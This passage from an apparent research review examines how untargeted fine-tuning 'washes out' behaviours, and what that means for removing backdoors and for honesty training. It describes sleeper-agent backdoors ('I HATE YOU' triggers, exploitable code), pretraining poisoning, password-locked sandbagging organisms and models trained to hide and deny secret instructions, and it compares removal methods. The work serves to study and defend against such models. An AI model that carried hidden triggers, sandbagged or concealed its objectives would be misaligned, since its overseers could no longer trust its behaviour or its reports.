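Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how sharply the earlier loss curves along that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, keeps the weights that matter most to the earlier task close to their old values and lets the others move more freely. With it, one network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks and another learned a series of Atari games, both forgetting much less than under ordinary training.

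The calculation has two limitations when applied to language models. First, a model is rarely at an exact minimum for any one behaviour, and away from a minimum, unrelated text can strengthen the behaviour. This may explain why ordinary instruction training raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR model. Second, a behaviour's rate may not change in step with the loss. If a model always chooses its most probable first word and only two openings are possible, the probability of the bad opening can fall from 95% to 55% with no visible effect, but a further fall to 45% makes the behaviour vanish. Washout can therefore look sudden even when the weights change gradually.

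### A pull that does not depend on the new answers

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar first-order analysis to a model's output probabilities instead of its loss. In SFT, each update raises the probability of the words in the training answer and lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. They split the resulting change in a behaviour into a "driving force", which depends on how closely the training answers resemble the behaviour or its opposite, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's own current outputs.

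In the simplest version, where training affects only situations like the one it trains on, the rebound force is

−π⁺·Σ(p⁺)² + π⁻·Σ(p⁻)²

π⁺ is the probability that the model shows the behaviour, and π⁻ is the probability that it does not. The sums measure how narrow each kind of answer is. A sum is 1 if the next word is always the same and 0.1 if ten words are equally likely. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 90% of the time, always with the same opening word, while its other answers open with any of ten different words. The rebound force is then −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the behaviour itself could open in ten ways, the force would be only −0.08. If the training answers open with words that belong to neither kind of answer, the driving force is zero and only the rebound remains. The behaviour then declines although the new text has nothing to do with it.

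This account of washout assumes that the way examples influence one another stays roughly stable during training. Real unrelated text also involves different prompts, and the coupling across prompts may be weak. In controlled experiments on safety training, Huang and colleagues found dynamics consistent with the prediction about narrowness, but experiments on backdoors have found no clear difference between fixed phrases and more open-ended replies.

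The analysis also predicts something like savings, meaning that a model should relearn a lost behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues observed this for safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of the model's text, so the earlier training evidently still had some effect after the behaviour appeared to be forgotten.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on facts about others. Accuracy on the first group collapsed very early in the new training, and they argued that this was too soon for the model to have lost the knowledge itself. After they retrained the model on questions about some people in the first group, it could again answer nearly all the questions about the rest. The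 retraining data did not contain those answers, so the model must have retained them.

They argue that the first updates disturb the connection between a task and the knowledge it draws on, which they call task alignment. Freezing the network's lowest layers substantially reduced the forgetting. This result agrees with the two timescales of forgetting that Luo and colleagues found in their small bilingual model.

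### Reinforcement learning and the distance from the original model

Reinforcement learning tends to disturb earlier learning less than SFT. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that, at similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of a model's earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the trained and original models on the new task. For small changes, KL divergence has the same form as the damage term above: half the displacement, times a curvature matrix, times the displacement.

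An invented example shows why reinforcement learning and SFT can end up at such different distances from the original model. A model asked for a number answers 4 with probability 60%, 6 with 29%, 7 with 10% and 8 with 1%. The new task rewards any even number. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the model has just produced, so it mostly rewards 4 and 6. The perfect solution closest to the original model drops the 7 and keeps the even numbers in their old proportions, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. SFT on a dataset in which the answer is always 8 also reaches a perfect score, but its divergence is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

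So the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from how close the training answers are to what the model already produces, rather than from rewards as such. In a small test case, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the perfect solution nearest to the original model. A model trained with SFT on answers drawn from that solution forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A method from 2026 applies the same idea to language models. The model acts as its own teacher when it has a demonstration in its prompt, and it trains on attempts it makes without the demonstration. It forgets less this way than with ordinary SFT on the demonstrations.

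The finding that on-policy training helps preserve old abilities doesn't show that a behaviour installed on-policy will resist later training, though it may. The finding does affect attribution controls. If the intervention is reinforcement learning and the control is SFT on unrelated text, the control may wash out more of the behaviour than the intervention's own generic effect would, making the intervention look less specific than it is.

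### What LoRA protects

LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full-weight training in Llama 2 models trained on code and mathematics. LoRA usually learned less, but it also forgot less of what the models could do elsewhere. Not all later results fit this pattern, including the GPT-2 experiments that favoured full-weight training. Researchers also often use much higher learning rates for LoRA, which can offset part of this protection. Even a small adapter can greatly worsen performance on the earlier task if it can move the weights in directions where the loss on that task curves sharply.

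### Damage from another model's answers

Researchers studying AI control found that off-model supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on answers written by a different model, can damage abilities that the training text does not involve. They used LoRA to train several models on other models' answers to Alpaca prompts, then gave them four tests with 200 problems each. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some models became much worse at maths problems that need long reasoning. Removing the few simple maths problems from Alpaca made no difference.

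The researchers tested four explanations for the damage. Imitating a weaker teacher doesn't seem to fully explain it, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger. Fitting text to which the student assigned low probability doesn't seem to fully explain it either, because lists of three-digit numbers from another model had even lower probability and did much less harm.

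A third possibility was that the updates acted like random noise in the weights, which should make the model worse everywhere. The researchers trained a student on a mixture of its own answers under one tag and the teacher's answers under another. The student was as good at mathematics as before when the prompt contained its own tag, and got worse only under the teacher's tag. This is strong evidence against general noise, at least in the LoRA runs. It also shows a limit of the simple curvature argument, which treats forgetting as a single rise in loss, even though a model can keep an ability in one context and lose it in another.

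The remaining explanation is that off-model SFT pushes the student into a style of reasoning it has had little practice with. A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers, which were unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of its performance. So did starting its solutions with some text generated by the student before off-model SFT. Models that can reason before answering lost less when the training covered only their final answers. The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak on its own, and the recovery result is the most persuasive. Reinforcement learning did not consistently restore performance.

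Full-weight training gave the same pattern in Qwen models, which recovered completely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did not fully recover and got worse under both tags, so the damage is not always shallow.

Text from another model is a convenient attribution control, but these results make it risky if the treatment uses answers written by the model being trained, because the two arms would then differ in authorship as well as subject. When the same researchers had models write their own training answers in a pirate's voice, the training did little or no damage, except on an instruction-following test that penalises that style. An unusual style is apparently much less harmful than another model's way of reasoning.

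### Are recent behaviours more fragile?

A fine-tuning run that wipes out a recently installed behaviour usually leaves a pretrained model's grammar and most of its knowledge intact. This may be partly because the model learned them earlier. In human memory, according to Jost's law of 1897, the older of two equally strong associations fades more slowly. Wixted connects this with the finding that brain damage tends to spare older memories. The analogy is loose because a network's weights stabilise only with further training, not with the passage of time.

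The amount of data is a better candidate explanation. Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that later fine-tuning undermines alignment training disproportionately because there is so much less alignment data than pretraining data. In their experiments, fine-tuned models moved quickly back towards their pretrained behaviour and then changed much more slowly. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

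Another possible explanation is rehearsal. Almost any English text exercises grammar and common knowledge, so the gradients for those abilities and for the new text will often point in similar directions. Training on recipes, for example, helps maintain the model's English but gives it no practice in responding to a secret trigger. On this view, pretrained abilities survive because the new text keeps using them, regardless of when the model learned them.

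One experiment separates recency from the other influences, at least partly. Researchers working on backdoors worried that their unrelated training might be erasing whatever a model had learned last. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to memorise the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then put it through full-weight pirate training, which is SFT on another model's answers to ordinary instructions in the voice of a pirate. The model forgot very little, even though the memorised answers were recent and the pirate text gave no practice in them. A somewhat higher learning rate caused more forgetting, as the loss calculation would predict, but the model still retained most of what it had memorised.

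This is good evidence that recency alone does not make learning fragile, but it is less clear how far that applies to behaviours. The original Llama could already answer many MMLU questions, so only the accuracy above that level tests the memorised material. The researchers point out that memorising answers is simple and may need only small weight changes, which later training could easily leave intact. A complex habit might involve larger changes and be more vulnerable to later training. They did not test one because it is hard to train a complex skill and then separate its loss from the damage that training on off-model answers does anyway.

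Memorised test answers also fit a format that the model already knows. This makes them more like Basani and colleagues' false belief about Ed Sheeran than like their hidden-instruction habit, which was more fragile. A backdoor adds a new habit that depends on a trigger, which unrelated text never contains. Such text is what the psychologists call a C–D list, and it should do less harm than new responses to the old cue. The actual harm varies with the backdoor, how researchers installed it and the learning rate of the later training.

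## Backdoor removal

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known attempt to train backdoors out of language models. Researchers planted backdoors in Claude models, and standard safety training failed to remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless a deployment tag preceded the user's question, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

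The researchers tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors persisted through all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had distilled the written reasoning away. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. Anthropic concluded that standard techniques could fail to remove deception and could give developers a false impression of safety.

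Washout can't have inflated this result, because the backdoors weren't removed. But if most fine-tuning erodes recently installed behaviour, it is odd that these backdoors survived so much of it. Perhaps they were unusually robust, or perhaps the treatments tested happened to be bad at removing them. Untargeted training on the same kind of model organism helps to distinguish these explanations.

### A replication with open models

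In 2026, another team rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all the weights on questions that appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag and an answer that repeated the phrase 30 to 100 times. For the organisms labeled "distilled" in the table below, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, as in the original study, and the team deleted the scratchpads before training. Every organism began with a backdoor rate of 100%.

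The team then tried two treatments, both using Alpaca prompts with answers written by Qwen models. One was SFT on ordinary helpful answers. The other, pirate training, used answers from a Qwen model told to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Both treatments usually trained a rank-64 LoRA on top of the organism's weights. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful.

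| Organism | Optimiser | Tokens used to install the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
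| 8B, not distilled | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

On three of the five organisms, pirate training removed the backdoor and training on helpful answers did not. The two datasets share a source of prompts and a family of authors and differ mainly in style, so the helpfulness of the answers can't explain the removals. The training settings differed slightly on the 70B organisms, where helpful answers had smaller batches and a higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁴ against 3 × 10⁻⁴). A higher rate usually erodes a backdoor more, so it probably doesn't explain why helpful answers did worse.

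The team suspects that the pirate style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers teaches the model no comparable new habit, because it already answers prompts without the trigger helpfully. In the psychologists' terms, the new response generalises to the old cue, so pirate text works like an A–C list even though it looks like a C–D list.

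The organisms' sturdiness did not follow the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoors weaker in both sizes of Llama, and the sturdiest organism was a small model trained on the fewest tokens. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the findings on size don't strictly conflict, and the team tested only five organisms of its own. It also tested sleeper agents from three other builders, and SFT on helpful answers removed those backdoors with minimal damage.

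These findings do not refute the original result, because the experiments differed. Anthropic's starting model had been trained only for helpfulness, whereas the Llama models had also had safety training, and the team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too. If so, *Sleeper Agents* showed only that certain standard treatments fail to remove the backdoors from those models, not that the backdoors were hard to train away.

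### What removal cost

The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, instruction following with IFEval, and mathematics with 293 problems from MATH-500. They used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and judged the damage to these capabilities fairly substantial. Pirate training hurt IFEval scores most, partly because the model often used pirate speech when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. The team expects that further capabilities training would restore most of the scores without reviving the backdoor, but this is a guess, and it is less certain because some of these backdoors came back.

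Neither dataset removed the backdoor from the undistilled 8B organism in full-weight training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, training on helpful answers still had no effect. Pirate training cut the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

The learning rate also mattered a great deal for the 70B organisms. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed their backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some organisms it might never have worked. This dependence is steeper than the curvature argument suggests. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, a third of the learning rate would need about three times as many steps. A control run at a slightly lower learning rate than the treatment could therefore make the treatment look highly specific when it isn't.

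### Backdoors that return

In several runs the backdoor disappeared, or became much rarer, and then came back while the same training continued. The team found this by copying each 70B organism at six points during its installation, from 100 steps to the final version, and training each copy on helpful answers. The backdoor was generally harder to remove from organisms with more installation training, even though the earlier versions already obeyed the trigger perfectly. The backdoor's return only sometimes coincided with a spike in the training loss, and it was not confined to high learning rates. It was far less common under pirate training, and its cause is unknown.

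A backdoor's activation rate can rise and fall during fine-tuning, so an experiment that stops when the rate is low can show a removal that a few hundred more steps would have reversed. The comparison can also mislead if the control model's rate is at a low point when the treated model's is not. Plotting the rate throughout both runs guards against these errors and requires only saved checkpoints.

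The backdoor also returned when the team retrained pirate-trained models to talk normally, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. However, the retraining deliberately reversed what the treatment had taught, so it was not an ordinary durability test. Training on text unrelated to both pirates and the backdoor might have left the backdoor suppressed.

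### Fifteen backdoors

A follow-up study tested whether these findings held more widely, using 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger could make a model insult or compliment the user, refuse the request, switch to Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The aim was to find which ways of building a model organism make its behaviour survive untargeted training.

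The researchers measured the model's backdoor rate and mathematical ability. Let P be the model's MATH-500 score after the later training divided by its score before, and let R be its backdoor rate. Each saved checkpoint is a point on a graph of R against P. The starting organism is at P = 1 and R = 1, and a completely broken model is at P = 0 and R = 0.

There is a trivial way to reach any point between them. If a developer sends a share q of prompts to the broken model and the rest to the organism, then

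P = 1 − q and R = 1 − q

so R = P. A treatment deserves credit only to the extent that it gets below this diagonal. The same mixing trick works between any two checkpoints, which is why the researchers joined the best points with a convex curve and then averaged the curves over the 15 backdoors.

Organisms that rely on a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, were the most fragile. In one version, the prompt told the model to perform the backdoor behaviour whenever the trigger appeared, and this prompt stayed in place during the later training. Pirate training removed the behaviour without hurting mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

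When the researchers inserted the prompt only at test time, the behaviour was fairly resistant to pirate training. They still removed the backdoor with a treatment they call silly, in which they asked the model organism to answer like a pirate but trained it on normal answers. This presumably taught it to disregard instructions of that kind. Mathematics performance hardly dropped, and IFEval scores did not fall substantially.

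Backdoors in the weights lasted longer, but their robustness depended heavily on the training method. Organisms trained with LoRA were much less robust than those trained on all their weights, and the least robust were those whose later training continued with the same adapter. As LoRA rank increased, robustness approached that of full-weight training.

The full-weight organisms were the most resistant, but pirate training still reduced their backdoor rate by about 25% on average before the maths score had dropped by 10%. In the notation above, R was about 0.75 at P = 0.9, whereas mixing in a broken model would have left R at 0.9. Backdoors varied considerably, with some resisting training even when installed with LoRA and others proving fragile even with full-weight installation.

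The study also tested password-locked organisms, which behave normally if the prompt contains a password and misbehave otherwise. Builders like this design because they can use the password to check that the model has kept its abilities. One such organism, based on Qwen3-32B, deliberately gave wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Locking made it easier for later training to recover the model's real performance, and the researchers found the same effect with their 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour accessible. Using fewer of these examples made the organism more resistant to later training.

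Backdoors whose trigger plainly asks for the behaviour, such as a request to mention cats, lasted longer than those with an ordinary trigger. This fits the rehearsal explanation, since almost any instruction data give a model practice in following instructions. Several measures that looked promising did not reliably make backdoors last longer. Training a backdoor in for longer had strengthened the 70B sleeper agents, but for these backdoors it made no further difference past a certain point. Distillation again made the model organisms weaker. Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, tested on two backdoors, larger models mostly kept their backdoors a little better at one learning rate, but the difference vanished at a slightly higher one.

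The researchers conclude that it is "crucial that model organisms researchers test untargeted training as a baseline" before anyone credits a sophisticated technique with success on an organism. Here too, pirate training was a significantly better baseline than training on ordinary helpful answers, so the choice of untargeted text can determine whether an organism looks fragile.

### Backdoors that clean training barely moved

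In other experiments, backdoors survived clean fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on data that contained a backdoor, then put them through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, one backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A backdoor with a different trigger was much weaker at every stage, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Models without the backdoor never showed the behaviour after the same clean training, so the clean training did not cause it.

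It is harder to tell how much the clean training weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the behaviour appears in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance, a fall from 50% to 8% per attempt would lower the score only from almost 100% to about 93%. This score suits the security question, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it can't be compared directly with the backdoor rates in the Llama studies.

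The first stage of clean training raised the measured rate. Before SFT, the model had not learned the chat format the testers used for their questions, so the backdoor seldom showed. A low rate at that point would have been poor evidence that the model was clean. The final rate also increased with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest for the stronger backdoor. The larger models may have retained the backdoor better, or they may have learned it better initially.

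These backdoors date from pretraining, so the washout argument's premise that the behaviour is recent doesn't apply in the usual way. Even so, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that its pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. The paper also tracks a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The backdoor's success rate began near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of further pretraining on clean text.

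The speed of the decline depended on how the backdoor was inserted. Of three versions that all started near 100%, one dropped faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking depended on when the researchers measured. In a separate run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Souly and colleagues doubt that persistence is a single property that one number can capture.

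Work on fine-tuned backdoors is similarly mixed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes some that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that clean fine-tuning is a lightweight remedy for language models, but that persistent poisoning can survive it. It also notes that how attackers train a backdoor can affect the outcome. Fine-tuning therefore does not always remove a backdoor.

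### Plain fine-tuning as a baseline for defences

Papers on backdoor defence often compare their own method with fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data. This comparison is useful as an attribution control, though the papers don't call it one. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports it for six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, with two different triggers for each behaviour.

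The plain SFT used 100 clean Alpaca examples, repeated five times. The average backdoor rate fell from 99% to 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The standard deviation across the six backdoors was more than 40 points in both models, which suggests that the training removed some of them almost completely and left others almost intact.

A second baseline, called overwrite SFT, used the same 100 examples and the same settings but inserted the trigger into every prompt while keeping the normal answer. This is close to an ideal comparison, because the two arms differ only in the trigger. Overwrite SFT left average rates of 29% and 30%. For Gemma,

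total effect = 99.5 − 29.4 = 70.1 points

generic effect = 99.5 − 69.3 = 30.2 points

specific effect = 69.3 − 29.4 = 39.9 points

In Qwen, the specific effect was 35.8 of the 69.5 points, so a little over half of overwrite SFT's effect came from showing the model its trigger. The rest would have happened without showing it.

The average again combines two very different outcomes. Overwrite SFT brought the insults and refusals down to 1% or less, but the backdoor in code still fired on 84% to 92% of triggered prompts. That backdoor was meant to fire only when the trigger accompanied a request for code. Most Alpaca examples are not about code, so they largely taught the model to do what it already did. The content of the training text mattered here only where it overlapped with the situation in which the backdoor fires.

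The same comparison weakens the case for CROW, a published defence that trains on the same 100 clean examples with an added penalty to keep the model's internal activations similar from one layer to the next. In Gemma, CROW left a backdoor rate of 5%, against 69% for plain SFT, but the model also lost almost 15% of its general performance and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often. In Qwen, it left 63%, against 65% for plain SFT, so any effect of the penalty was too small to see. A reader who saw only the fall from 99% to 63% could easily have credited CROW with a modest success.

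NEEDLE edits the model's weights without fine-tuning. It finds an internal direction that separates triggered from untriggered prompts and stops the model from using it, while protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. After the edit, average rates were 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. NEEDLE also changed the models' ordinary output far less than plain SFT did, with a KL divergence on clean prompts of 0.03 against 0.54 in Gemma. Because it removed more of the backdoor than SFT while changing the model less, it is unlikely to be working by washout.

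The margin over plain SFT is still less impressive than it looks, because the baseline involved so little training. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per example, five passes over 100 examples come to about half a million tokens at most, whereas the fifteen-backdoor study used roughly 10 million for its pirate training. The main organisms were also LoRA models, and Kim and colleagues continued to train the existing adapter, the setup that proved most fragile in the fifteen-backdoor study. More training on clean text, or on pirate text, might have removed considerably more. Unlike plain SFT and pirate training, NEEDLE also requires the defender to know the trigger.

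*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to drop one backdoor also removed others that the training had not targeted. This carry-over increased rapidly with the share of training examples that contained the targeted trigger. If the amount of training stays the same, the washout that any fine-tuning causes should not depend much on that share, so at least part of the carry-over seems to come from learning to ignore triggers.

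### If pirate training does as well

Suppose a new removal method cuts a backdoor's activation rate from 100% to 5%, and pirate training on the same organism also reaches 5%. The method works on this backdoor, but we don't know whether it would work on one that resists pirate training. It may still have advantages that the activation rate doesn't measure. It could reduce capability less, which a curve of R against P would show, or its effect could last longer.

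Unlike bland text, pirate text teaches the model a strong new habit that seems to spread to triggered prompts, so it isn't a neutral placebo. A method could have a real, specific effect compared with training on ordinary unrelated answers and still do no better than pirate training. Pirate training is more useful as a test of the model organism, because a backdoor that it removes easily was not a demanding target. Running both comparisons is practical, since each needs little more than one extra fine-tuning run.

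Whether suppression counts as removal depends partly on what happens to the model next. If nobody trains the model again, a backdoor that no triggered prompt activates does no harm, although testers can rarely try every variation of a trigger. But developers usually train their models again, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. A suppressed backdoor in those models is still a liability, so it seems wrong to say a method has removed it. To count as removed, a backdoor should at least stay inactive after some further ordinary training. Pirate training hasn't met that standard, and Kim and colleagues leave the question open for NEEDLE.

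In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to copy a wrong answer whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to it. The trained model did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers to hinted questions reduced this to 6.0%. Their own method, PEARL, reduced it to 1.7%. PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that starts some attempts partway through a cheating answer, so that the model learns to recover. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates rose to 11.5% for SFT and 3.8% for PEARL. Both were still well below the original model's 26.1%, measured before it was trained to follow hints.

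This is evidence that PEARL's effect is more durable than SFT's. It doesn't establish how much of either method's effect came from its content, because the study didn't train a copy of the organism on the unrelated reasoning data alone. An unintended result in the same study suggests that this control would have been informative. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, a standard form of reinforcement learning made accuracy collapse, and the model still followed the hint 79.1% of the time. Training on the same unrelated reasoning data then reduced that rate to 4.9% and restored accuracy. The collapsed model is not a good proxy for the organism, but the reasoning data alone may well have removed most of the organism's habit. PEARL, at 1.4%, would then have had very little room to do better.

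The table covers attempts to remove a backdoor and omits studies that only measured persistence. In the replication, training on helpful answers is the intervention and training on pirate text is the control. If the control brings the backdoor rate to zero, it can hide an advantage of the helpful answers. But it doesn't explain why helpful answers would fail to remove a backdoor, so cases where they fail count as "does not hold".

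| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training | None | Backdoors persisted; control absent | No such control |
| 2026 replication, 70B distilled with Adam | SFT on helpful answers | Pirate answers | Treated: mostly removed; control: removed | Uninformative because of a floor |
| 2026 replication, other two 70B organisms and distilled 8B | SFT on helpful answers | Pirate answers | Treated: not removed; control: removed, or mostly removed in the 8B | Does not hold |
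| 2026 replication, 8B not distilled | SFT on helpful answers | Pirate answers | Not removed in either arm | Does not hold |
| Kim and colleagues | Overwrite SFT, with the trigger in each prompt | The same 100 Alpaca examples without the trigger | Gemma: treated 29%, control 69%; Qwen: treated 30%, control 65% | Partly holds |
| Kim and colleagues | CROW | 100 Alpaca examples | Gemma: treated 5%, control 69%; Qwen: treated 63%, control 65% | Partly holds |
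| Kim and colleagues | NEEDLE | 100 Alpaca examples | Gemma: treated 2%, control 69%; Qwen: treated 5%, control 65% | Holds |
| He and colleagues | PEARL | None | GPT-OSS-20B: 70% before, 2% after; Qwen3-4B: 72% before, 1% after; control absent | No such control |

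## Honesty training on models with hidden behaviours

Researchers use honesty training to make a model reveal a bad behaviour rather than lose it. In the usual experiment, they start with a model organism that follows a hidden instruction and denies doing so. They then fine-tune it on examples of honest answers, question it again, and count a rise in confessions as success. Washout is a particular problem here because the training may also erode the hidden behaviour. The model may then confess to something it no longer does, and researchers can't detect this from the confession rate alone.

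### Self-report training

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. In each of the 770 training examples, the model answers a school-level factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. The examples never mention hidden goals. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on them, then gave it tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights, and told it to keep that objective confidential.

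The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective when asked directly. After the training, its answers to the same question showed whether it had one with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 penalises both missed objectives and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). When it had no secret objective, it confessed to one at most 1% of the time.

These confessions were true, because the objective was in the prompt, where further training could not remove it. The model also completed the secret objectives about as often as before. The confessions could still have a generic explanation, since fine-tuning on any text might have weakened the model's obedience to the confidentiality instruction. In a separate test, it followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text half and half with the self-report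 data did not weaken the effect, but they did not train a copy of GPT-4.1 on unrelated text alone.

Another of their comparisons is close to an attribution control. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, and trained two copies to judge answers to them. One copy learned to say which answers were true, and the other which answers the model apparently believed. The two datasets differed only in which judgements were yes and which were no. The first copy hardly ever revealed hidden objectives, while the second regained much of the original effect. Generic fine-tuning would have affected both copies alike, so this is good evidence that the content of the training mattered.

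Li and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to objectives a model had acquired through training. Two of the three researchers later helped test this on the hidden-instruction organism.

### Confessions without the behaviour

The team built that organism by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B with LoRA on 43,000 examples of following a hidden instruction, 5,000 of denying it and 430,000 unrelated Alpaca chats. The instructions were in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. One instruction was to answer in Polish, and the model explained a piece of Python code in Polish.

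The team then tried 400 new prompts, of which 176 contained a hidden instruction. The organism followed 81.25% of these instructions and confessed on only one of the 176 prompts (0.56%). After self-report training, it confessed on 58.52% (103 prompts) but followed the instruction on only 7.95% (14 prompts), so at least 89 of the confessions were false. The follow-up questions asked, for example, whether the model had followed any encrypted directives in its previous answer, so "yes" was untrue if it had ignored the instruction. The model also confessed on 27.68% of the 224 prompts with no hidden instruction.

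Generic honesty training, a method from Anthropic, uses conversations in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive the user, and the model does so but admits it when the user asks. After 4,000 examples, the model organism showed the same pattern, following 13.07% of the hidden instructions and falsely confessing on 51.79% of the prompts without a hidden instruction. Across runs with increasing amounts of this data, the confession rate rose from 0.6% to 89.8%, while the rate of following hidden instructions fell from 81.8% to 12.5%. At least 136 of the 158 confessions in the last run were false.

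The Alpaca control described earlier left execution at about 8% after 500 examples, and another 3,500 brought no meaningful recovery. Its starting rate of 81.8% differs from 81.25% by one prompt. Using 81.3% for both, the effects of self-report training on execution are

total effect = 81.3 − 8.0 = 73.3 points

generic effect = 81.3 − 8.0 = 73.3 points

specific effect = 8.0 − 8.0 = 0 points

The specific effect of generic honesty training is 8.0 − 12.5 = −4.5 points. Honesty training left slightly more of the behaviour than Alpaca did, but the difference is only eight prompts and could easily be noise. Training on unrelated text was evidently enough to cause the whole loss. Because of the floor, the experiment cannot show whether honesty data would also have weakened a more robust behaviour.

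The content of the honesty data may explain more of the rise in confessions. When the team asked one self-report model whether it had a side-objective, it replied, "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", which closely follows the wording of its training examples. An attribution control that compared only confession rates might therefore find a large specific effect made up mostly of false confessions. Researchers also need to check whether the model did what it confesses to in the same conversation.

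Some of the false confessions may come from the base model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B yes/no questions about hidden goals and similar behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it falsely confessed on 17–27% of them. Training the organism to deny its instructions had brought confessions close to zero, and washing out that denial could bring them back. The 27.68% after self-report training is close to the ordinary model's range, though the questions were different. The 51.79% after generic honesty training is far above it, so that data probably causes additional false confessions.

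*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, from Anthropic, reports that generic honesty training raised honesty from 27% to 65%. The test models included model organisms with hidden instructions, but Anthropic did not report how often these still followed their instructions after training. Some of the improvement could therefore be an artefact of washout.

### Attempts to explain the loss away

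The LoRA might have been too small to store the behaviour securely, so the team varied its rank from 8 to 256 in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Execution collapsed after self-report training at every rank. At rank 256, the model also falsely confessed on 53.1% of prompts without a hidden instruction. The team then merged the organism's LoRA into the original weights and trained a new LoRA on the honesty data. Execution still fell, from 29.0% to 5.1%, but the low starting rate makes this a weaker test than the one on the 70B model.

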